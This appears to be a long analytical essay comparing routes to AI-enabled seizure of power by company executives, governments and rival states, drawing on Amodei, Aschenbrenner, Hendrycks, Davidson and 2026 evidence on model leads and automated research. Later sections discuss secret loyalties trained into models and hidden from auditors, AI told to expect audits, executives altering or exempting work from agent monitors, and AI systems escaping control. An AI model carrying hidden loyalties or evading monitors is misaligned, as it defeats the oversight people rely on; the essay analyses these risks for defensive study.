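The first of several objections Hadshar discusses in the profile is that concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitors to race against, a single world power would have no equal to fight, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. She replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers without a dictator, and that the struggle to become the sole power could make everyone more reckless. She doesn't claim to know whether the overall effect on other AI risks would be good or bad.

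Hadshar isn't very convinced by the argument that life under concentrated power might be comfortable. AI could make nearly everyone rich, a secure ruler would gain little from torturing dissidents, and the person in charge might have good intentions, but people would still depend permanently on the ruler's goodwill. A small group might also impose its present moral errors on everyone, as the Romans or Victorians could have done.

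Hadshar accepts that power might stay distributed without any special effort, because AI might not become capable enough, progress might not accelerate much, or voters, journalists and existing institutions might resist successfully. She still thinks the risk is high enough to worry about. In the interview she said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her case therefore depends on forecasts of future AI, though she doesn't think it requires a massive intelligence explosion.

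Others might think the problem is too hard to solve. If one developer gained exclusive access to vastly superior AI, outsiders might have no way to restrain it, and powerful people could block safeguards before then. Hadshar replies that nobody yet knows how strong these obstacles will be, and that most powerful people have their own reasons to resist a power grab.

She takes the danger of backfiring more seriously. Publicity about coups could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to seize power before somebody else does. Protection against one group can also strengthen another. For example, oversight of companies can give officials more control. She favours work that plotters would find hard to exploit, such as transparency rules and tests for hidden loyalties, over detailed accounts of how to stage a coup. That advice is in some tension with Forethought's report, which she co-wrote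 and which contains such accounts, though it would be difficult to design defences without describing the attack.

A LessWrong reader called the profile a solid write-up but criticised it for leaving out a ban on superintelligence until people know how to use it well, which was the reader's preferred measure. The omission matters because a ban would keep the most dangerous tools from both executives and presidents, while many of the profile's proposals restrain one more than the other. However, a ban would need governments strong enough to enforce it, and it would not stop a president from using existing AI to watch opponents. Hadshar's reading list now includes an interview with Kokotajlo about his plan to avoid the outcomes in *AI 2027*, but her list of measures still does not include a ban.

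Some readers also thought the focus on coups was too narrow. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* wasn't confident that the future would go well even if an existing government, such as that of the United States, used AI to control the world. A reader of Forethought's report argued that if one government controlled an AI powerful enough to dominate the world, people in every other country would have no say in how it used that power, even if its own citizens had elected it and nobody had staged a coup.

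## Analyses that put states or foreign rivals first

Writers who start from rivalry between countries, rather than the struggle for power inside one, tend to rank governments first. Some also think companies are too weak to compete with states.

### Amodei's order

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, contains one of the few explicit rankings. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems cleverer than the best human experts, and asks who might use it to seize power. He worries most about those with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression, and he lists four kinds of actor "in order of severity".

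| Place | Actor | Why it worries him | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | It governs the country that is second in AI and likeliest to overtake the United States, and it already uses AI for surveillance, including of the Uyghurs | China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
| 2 | Democracies that compete in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards against using its army and spies on its own people | The safeguards exist, though some are eroding, and democracies need some of these tools for defence |
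| 3 | Other non-democratic countries with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and the AI running there | They don't develop frontier models, and most are less repressive than China |
| 4 | AI companies | They control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do is illegal or very suspicious |

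Amodei seems to use "severity" to mean more than the harm a successful takeover would do, because his reasons are mostly about means and past behaviour, which affect how likely a takeover is. He gives no probabilities, so under his ranking the companies could be slightly less dangerous than the Chinese government or a hundred times less.

The first entry in Amodei's ranking also covers two routes. He thinks AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome inside China, where the party already rules. He also fears that a country with a large lead in AI could overpower all the others, and his worst case is a global dictatorship that combines the two. A reader who cares only about a coup in the United States can set most of this aside, which leaves the American government ranked ahead of the American companies.

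Amodei names four tools that a would-be autocrat could use: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. A government can buy weapons openly and often has legal powers to intercept communications, while a company that did either on a large scale would draw police attention. But a company already has the tools for propaganda and strategic advice. Amodei says it could use its products to "brainwash" its users, and it would have the best strategic adviser before anyone else. He also expects sufficiently powerful AI to be able to break into any computer system, so a company with such an AI could carry out surveillance too, and only the fear of getting caught would stop it.

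Amodei's fourth-place ranking of AI companies does not account for the power their owners could gain through wealth, which he discusses in a separate part of the essay. There he imagines AI and chip companies with revenues of about $3 trillion a year and owners worth trillions of dollars. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American economic output, which would be some $600 billion today, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion. He worries that a small group could use such wealth to effectively control government policy. He does not rank that danger against the other four, so his list would not include an AI executive who became one of Hadshar's oligarchs.

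### A company head ranking companies

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies he ranks fourth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling this "somewhat awkward". His first recommendation, to stop selling chips and data centres to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Anthropic therefore supplies AI to a government that Amodei ranks second.

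However, Amodei included companies on the list, though a chief executive who only wanted to protect his business could have left them off. He wrote that ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough to govern them. He suggested that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for remedies like these than for its warnings.

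Given his interests, his admission that companies are dangerous is more credible than his judgement that they are the least dangerous of the four. He must know a great deal about what a chief executive can order inside such a company, but he says little about it in this entry. He treats each company as a single actor, and the promise about computing power is the closest he comes to discussing a plot by one executive against colleagues and country.

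### Aschenbrenner's two fears

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case for fearing China in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

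Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent AI could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the technological gap between the two sides in the 1991 Gulf War. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be decisive, but only with faster progress or a sudden advantage, such as hacking that could disable an army with older technology. He expects a lead of a couple of years to overcome nuclear deterrence too, because swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could find and destroy an enemy's missiles and submarines before the enemy could use them.

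In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete in AI, though many people thought American export controls on chips had prevented it. He thought China could build faster, having added about as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest training runs more than chips would. He also thought American companies protected their research so badly that Chinese spies could take the algorithms, or even a finished model.

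He fears a Chinese victory above all because an army and police force of obedient robots might make it permanent. He says he objects partly because democratic values are better, but also because nobody knows what the right values are, and he wants societies to keep the ability to notice their mistakes and change course.

Aschenbrenner doesn't conclude from this that the companies should be left to win the race. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that if private labs develop superintelligence, individual chief executives could plausibly have the power to "literally coup the US government". They wouldn't need their employees' cooperation, because AI would be doing most of the work. He also worries that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

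He therefore wants the government in charge, and expects it to take charge anyway by 2027 or 2028. This could happen without nationalisation if the companies merged more or less voluntarily and worked for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with money from Congress and perhaps Senate confirmation for the key officials. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, but that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long prevented it. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

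There is a gap in this argument. Officers who refuse illegal orders are one of the main safeguards he relies on, and he expects robots to replace soldiers. He sees clearly what obedient robots would do for a Chinese leader, but he wants the US government in control "regardless of the Administration". He does admit that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances on such a project would function. (Whether a centralised project would be safer overall depends on much else.)

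OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over a document he had shared with outside experts, and he launched an AI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a reason to persuade people that powerful AI was coming soon, but no obvious reason to rank China above chief executives. His dismissal might have made him more critical of private labs, though he also had first-hand experience of one.

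Aschenbrenner and Amodei both rank China first, but they disagree about how dangerous company insiders are. Amodei thinks that companies lack a state's advantages, while Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would make up for that lack.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government project like the one Aschenbrenner expects could provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks also led the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

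A country close to building superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to its rivals, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call a strategic monopoly. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. Stopping it is also much easier than matching it, because a training run is vulnerable to cyberattack and a data centre to missiles. If every government understands this, the threat of attack should deter them all from trying to build superintelligence.

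Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They expect that a secret American compound for building superintelligence would fail, because satellites would spot it and China would not wait for the result.

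The threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time. A new data centre in the desert is hard to hide, but an intelligence explosion driven mostly by better software, which worried Apollo Research, could happen inside buildings everybody already knows about. A fearful government might also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

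In their chapter on threats to national security, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss three sources of danger: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that escape control. They don't include a president or company executive who turns AI against his own country. They say that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable at home, but they treat the state as one actor with one interest, which leaves out the insiders Davidson worries about. This simplification is normal in the study of deterrence, so the omission isn't a judgement that insiders matter less.

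Deterrence might restrain some insiders anyway. If an executive tried to build overwhelming AI in secret, China would have as much reason to sabotage the data centres as if the president had ordered the work. Deterrence would be much less useful if AI systems the government already runs were secretly loyal to an insider, since satellite images would show foreign governments nothing new. A foreign government that did find out might even keep quiet because it welcomed its rival's troubles. A government would also need close control over its own AI companies to make its promises to other countries credible, and that control could help a president who wanted to misuse the companies.

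### Outgrowing the rest of the world

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out that accelerating growth could let a leading country pull further ahead without attacking anyone. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), which he describes as speculative, examined whether that country could outgrow all the others combined.

Today a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. If AI and robots could do every job, it could, because it could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce still more output. Economic growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.) He illustrates the effect with a formula for a country's output at time *t*:

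*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table uses invented figures, where *k* = 0.01 and one country starts with twice the output of the other.

| Time | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
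| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

At time 50 the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it must stop being realistic before then. Davidson's argument depends only on fast growth lasting long enough for the gap to become enormous.

Trade makes this harder. If countries trade freely, their economies grow together, so the outcome depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Hadshar therefore gives a threshold of more than half of world output. The United States produces only about a quarter, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

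Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times a 25% share would be 200%, so he presumably means the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they wouldn't need that increase.

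No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. Essential steps in making advanced chips, for example, are spread across many countries. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still produce more than half. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss.

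Davidson finds a different objection, that technology spreads, much more convincing. Countries that are behind can copy, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, and copying is easier than inventing. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If a German factory used an American AI to learn how to build robots that could build more robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban a great many profitable sales, against the wishes of American companies and many voters.

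He also considers whether a winning bloc would split. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and everyone might refuse to form the first bloc because they foresee this. He thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would have a government to stop its regions from breaking away. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

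Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, but he doesn't know whether any country would make one.

### How one route can lead to another

A domestic coup could provide that coordination. Davidson suggests that a small group that had taken over the United States might also want to dominate other countries, and could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then block the sales that companies and voters would otherwise insist on.

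So the insider and state-led routes can lead to the foreign one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the leading AI country has a 10% chance of a domestic coup, and that it goes on to outgrow the world in 50% of cases after a coup and 5% of cases otherwise.

(0.10 × 0.50) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095, or 9.5%

In this example, more than half of the cases in which one country dominates the rest start with a coup. Someone in Germany would count all of these cases as foreign domination, while an American might count the ones that start with a coup as a coup by a company executive or a president. Preventing coups in the United States would then be one of the best ways to protect Germany.

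The result depends on Davidson being right that technology would otherwise spread. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets. The reader expected that even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it was months or years ahead in an intelligence explosion and the rest of the world neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. If the chance of domination without a coup were 30% instead of 5%, the total would be 32%, and a coup would come first in only about a sixth of cases. But the reader's second condition is demanding, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack on the leader.

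In the written scenarios, fear of China also helps push the US government into mergers that remove the winner's domestic rivals. An analyst who ranks China first may therefore be right about the danger and still recommend something that helps a domestic plotter.

### Whether a company could beat a state

Amodei's reason for putting companies last can be extended into a general argument that no company could overpower the state it operates in. The state has an army, police and courts, and most people accept its right to use them. A company's power depends on data centres, which are large, stay in one place and need a great deal of electricity. The company would have to defeat the whole state, which could stop it just by cutting the power. The state could also act early, on suspicion. Aschenbrenner says that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, the federal government would of course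 step in.

Officials can also survive failures that would end a company executive's career. On AXRP, Davidson mentioned that opponents of Venezuela's leader had him jailed for a time, but he got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. An executive caught planting a secret loyalty would probably not get another chance.

History mostly supports the sceptics. The East India Company was much stronger than many of the states it fought abroad, and it conquered much of India with its own army. But it was much weaker than the British state and never threatened the government in London, which took over its territories in 1858.

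Davidson's post on growth includes an estimate of what a company would need to become stronger than everyone else by economic means. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month for nine months, it would have

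$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson thinks such speed is unlikely immediately after AI matches human workers. He estimates that capital would then double about once a year, so the company would need almost nine years even if nobody else built anything. He later added that the plan looked more plausible if one started counting after a software-driven intelligence explosion. A company would be better than a country at keeping its technology to itself, because it is easier to coordinate. But the government would have very strong security reasons to intervene long before the company owned half the world's factories, and Davidson concludes that the outcome is plausible but unlikely.

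Those who rank insiders high can accept nearly all of this, because the paths they worry about most don't involve an open fight. In Kastner's story, the chief executive never has to defeat the army, since the AI that advises the government is already loyal to him. Cutting the power to a data centre works as a defence only if officials know they are under attack and don't depend on that data centre for the warning. Aschenbrenner is certain that the government would step in, but it would first have to notice, and he worries that it might not until the intelligence explosion was well under way.

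The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against a company that builds its own army, but much weaker against one that has supplied the state's army. How much weaker depends on whether a hidden loyalty could get through military testing, and Davidson himself doubts that it could.

A state that can stop a company may not want to. Amodei notes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He thinks this helps explain why technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government and why the government opposes regulating AI. Davidson describes a company that, to keep its monopoly, fights antitrust cases in court, warns that interference would wreck the economy, and tries to make officials depend on its services. A president facing such a company could still send in inspectors,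 but might then lose the country's main source of growth and the software that runs its army.

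## Disagreements about capability: leads, automation and access

Amodei ranks AI companies last among the actors he fears, while Davidson names them alongside the executive branch as the key threats. They disagree partly about politics and partly about what the technology will do. The case for ranking insiders high assumes that one developer can get far ahead, that AI can replace the employees who might notice a plot or refuse to join it, and that the strongest AI stays with a few people. All three technical assumptions are at least partly measurable, and a fair amount of evidence about them has emerged in 2026.

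### How long a lead lasts

Most of the coup paths that best suit an executive require one company to be well ahead. But Kastner's fictional company leads by only three to six months, and the executives in the Apex story also have a lead of months. Both stories work only if a lead of a few months is enough.

Automated research is the usual reason for thinking it could be. Suppose company A is seven weeks ahead of company B, and that progress becomes ten times faster once a company's AI can do the research. A reaches that point first. By the time B gets there, A has spent seven weeks at the higher speed and has made 70 weeks of ordinary progress, or about 16 months' worth. The gap is simply

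length of the lead × speed-up

so a threefold speed-up would produce a gap of only 21 weeks. B then speeds up as well. It is still seven weeks behind on the calendar, but those weeks now contain much more progress. The leader could also try to make its position last. Forethought mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects, and thinks government centralisation could create a lead of many years.

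Even with 16 months of extra progress, A has only seven weeks before B reaches A's current level. A plotter could use that time to get strategic advice or break into computers. But armies take years to buy a weapons system, and B would match A's current AI long before the weapons entered service. A short lead is therefore much more useful for hacking than for hiding a loyalty in military hardware.

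So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has identified the top-scoring model at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

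However, those figures are for individual models, and a plotter would care about the company's lead. o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. In 2025, o3-pro and GPT-5 gave it another run of at least 119 days. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the two models are too close to tell apart, which makes the leads look shorter than they were.

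By another measure, the top companies were almost level. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. On this scale, a 22-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Voters may not be good judges of which model would be better at planning a coup, but the ratings don't show any company far ahead of the others.

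The rest of the world is further behind. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. These models are roughly what a journalist, an auditor or a small country could use without a leading company's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared them with closed models on hacking tasks, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the results. The table lists those results alongside three estimates from Epoch.

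| Comparison | Date of the evidence | Average gap or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, all tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, all tests | Since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

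The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap is six months. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch's overall estimate rose from three months in its previous study to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven.

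The United States' lead over China is a problem for anyone who ranks insiders high on the grounds that a short lead could become decisive. If a seven-week lead is enough for one company to overpower its government, an average lead of seven months ought to be more than enough for the United States to overpower China. The assumption therefore raises the danger from the foreign route as well, perhaps by more than it raises the danger from insiders.

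### What public releases leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Stix and colleagues expect some future systems to be used only inside the company. A company whose AI is speeding up its research has a reason not to sell access to it, because that would also help its competitors.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Epoch's data lists an early version without an overall score, so it could not have ranked first however capable it was. Epoch did have enough results for a separate index of hacking ability, and its analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on that index.

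But Mythos Preview wasn't seven months ahead of its nearest rival. AISI says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in the same month, also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. If every leading company keeps its best model back for four months, the public rankings are four months out of date but the gap between the companies is the same. A private lead is longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, which is a reason to be less confident in either a high or a low ranking for insiders.

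### How much of the research AI does

Davidson and Aschenbrenner argue that a chief executive would be far more dangerous without human researchers. Employees can refuse to build a secret loyalty into a model, or find one by accident. Suppose each person working on a model has a 1% chance of noticing a secret loyalty and reporting it, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, somebody would almost certainly report it. The chance would fall to 63% with 100 people and about 10% with ten.

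Automated AI research helps a president less than it helps company insiders, because the people most likely to obstruct a president are soldiers, officials and judges. It therefore raises insiders in the ranking relative to heads of state, at least until AI also replaces those people.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most here:

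- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution on its own.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the increase came in the five months after that.

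A human still supervises work at AL4, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the researchers have gone. But a supervisor who gives a general instruction and looks at the result will see much less than someone who wrote the code. If the tasks in that 26% used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35), not several times faster. AI also speeds up the other tasks it collaborates on, but the index does not measure by how much.

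Anthropic rated itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges that it used its own models to do so. Nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise. This sort of evidence calls for caution. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic report and models up to Claude Opus 4.6, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

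The figures on supervision may be the most worrying for the insider route. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

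This may be a sensible way to catch misbehaving agents, since nobody could read a billion decisions, but it puts a lot of trust in whoever controls the monitors. An agent carrying out the chief executive's instructions might not appear to be misbehaving, and an executive with enough authority could have the monitor changed or exempt certain work from it. Mint doesn't report who at Anthropic can do that, or how many people would find out.

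Human review is also under commercial pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review now limits the company's speed. A company in a race has an obvious reason to cut back on review, even if nobody there is thinking of a coup. According to The Decoder, one of the futures Anthropic has described has companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would have few potential whistle-blowers relative to its power.

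Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators would make up for some of the witnesses lost as AI takes over employees' work, and they would not work for the chief executive. Their effectiveness would depend on whether an executive could keep particular projects from them.

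### Whether AI research can accelerate by itself

A company can replace many of its researchers with AI without causing an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how quickly researchers find better ones, and usually the easiest improvements come first. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

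*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the speed of improvement, *b* is the effect of more capable AI on that speed, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. The total has to exceed 1 because an algorithm that is already 1% better must improve by 1% more each year just to keep the same percentage growth rate.

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put the available data into the model and found that, for help from AI to make up the difference, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

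Suppose *a* is 0.4, a figure invented for illustration. AI's help would then have to contribute more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1. At 9/15 of the required strength, it would contribute 0.36, for a total of 0.76. Progress would then gradually slow unless the company kept adding people or computers.

This is evidence that an intelligence explosion hasn't already started, but it isn't very strong evidence about 2027. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the 9% has been rising. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figure is lower. But the companies haven't published much of the data needed to settle this, such as how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces. A chief executive could learn that the threshold had been passed well before anyone outside the company.

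Shortages could also weaken the feedback loop as it gets going. AI researchers need chips for experiments, good data, and perhaps human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. Past algorithmic progress has depended on growing computing power, and a lack of electricity or money may limit that growth.

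A dangerous lead is still possible, because a plotter does not need acceleration to last forever. In the earlier example, A gets its 70 weeks of progress from only seven weeks at high speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that temporary acceleration could still matter. A company that kept buying chips could also pull ahead without meeting their condition.

Their distinction between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities may be more reassuring. AI might get very good at improving AI on research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. An executive planning a coup would need help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and perhaps weapons. Hacking is close to the programming that AI research already uses, so AI might get better at it too, but might not get better at persuading generals. An analyst who expects narrow acceleration should worry less about Kastner's quietly manipulative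 chief executive than about one who takes over computer systems.

### Who can use the strongest models

Forethought expected companies to keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and in 2026 they did. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. Anthropic limited it to its staff, a few customers, and the members of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme whose partners include Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

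These restrictions are very different from the exclusive access that would help someone stage a coup. Glasswing gives the model to large organisations that do not answer to Anthropic, including a competing AI developer. They can fix the weaknesses that an attacker would need, and they know what the model can do. A plotter would want defenders to be unprepared and no colleagues to have seen the model at work. It would be much more alarming if an executive were the only person at Anthropic with access to Mythos than if 50 companies had it, even though the public would lack access in both cases.

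Still, restricted release gives a company an unusual kind of power. Anthropic decides which banks, hospitals and governments can protect themselves first, and there are no agreed rules for that decision. A company that wanted to weaken an opponent would only have to leave it off the list. A faction outside the company might try to bribe, threaten or infiltrate the people who keep the list. (How far a government can simply order a company to hand over its model is a political question.)

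A company that keeps a model from the public because it is too dangerous could use the same reason to keep it from junior staff, and then from everyone outside the chief executive's office. The published accounts of Mythos and Astra give no evidence that executives have exempted themselves from such restrictions, which Forethought feared they would do.

With Mythos Preview, a small group would need fewer skilled hackers to carry out some attacks. If it could disable communications or payments during a disputed election, it might tip the crisis in its favour. Taking over a country would be harder, since the route to a coup by hacking that Forethought describes also requires an army that already uses autonomous weapons. Mythos is therefore better evidence that AI-assisted sabotage is near than that a company coup is near.

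A restricted capability doesn't stay restricted for long, at least at the current rate of progress. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

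A published fix shows an attacker where the weakness was, so working from one is easier than finding a weakness from scratch, as Mythos Preview can. Even so, an insider who hoped to be the only person with a powerful hacking tool might have half a year before others could download something similar. If research became ten times faster, that half-year would bring five years of ordinary progress, and the insider's advantage would be very large while it lasted.

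The spread of open models makes it harder for company insiders to seize power but makes other dangers worse. AISI warns that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a permanent risk of misuse, since nobody can take them back. A reader mainly worried about chief executives might welcome a short gap between closed and open models, while one mainly worried about terrorists or hostile states would want a longer gap.

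### Finding a hidden loyalty

Secret loyalties give the insider route its clearest advantage over the others, so it matters a great deal whether auditors can find them. Marks and colleagues tested a similar kind of detection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, failed.

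Four teams are too few to give a useful success rate, since three successes would not be surprising at any true rate from about 20% to 99%. The difference in the teams' access is more informative, because it supports Forethought's concern that auditors may not see enough of a model to find a loyalty. Anthropic's outside evaluators would be in a much better position with access to the training data as well as a chat window.

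More recent studies have built larger collections of models with hidden behaviours and used AI agents for some of the auditing. These agents generally find some hidden behaviours and miss others, and their success depends heavily on how the developers trained the behaviour into the model. In these experiments, researchers hid the objectives with methods available today, and the auditors knew there might be something to find. In a real plot, an executive with a large lead could have superhuman AI hide the loyalty, and could tell it to expect an audit.

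The plotter has to get past every audit, though. If each audit has a 30% chance of finding the loyalty and the audits are independent, the chance of getting past five of them is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Auditors who use the same methods will tend to miss the same things, so five similar audits would offer less protection. It would be better to have different organisations use different methods, and to keep old models to retest as the methods improve.

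Better auditing would lower the insider route in the ranking more than the state-led one, since a president can demand the army's obedience openly.

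## Disagreements about politics: control, intent and definition

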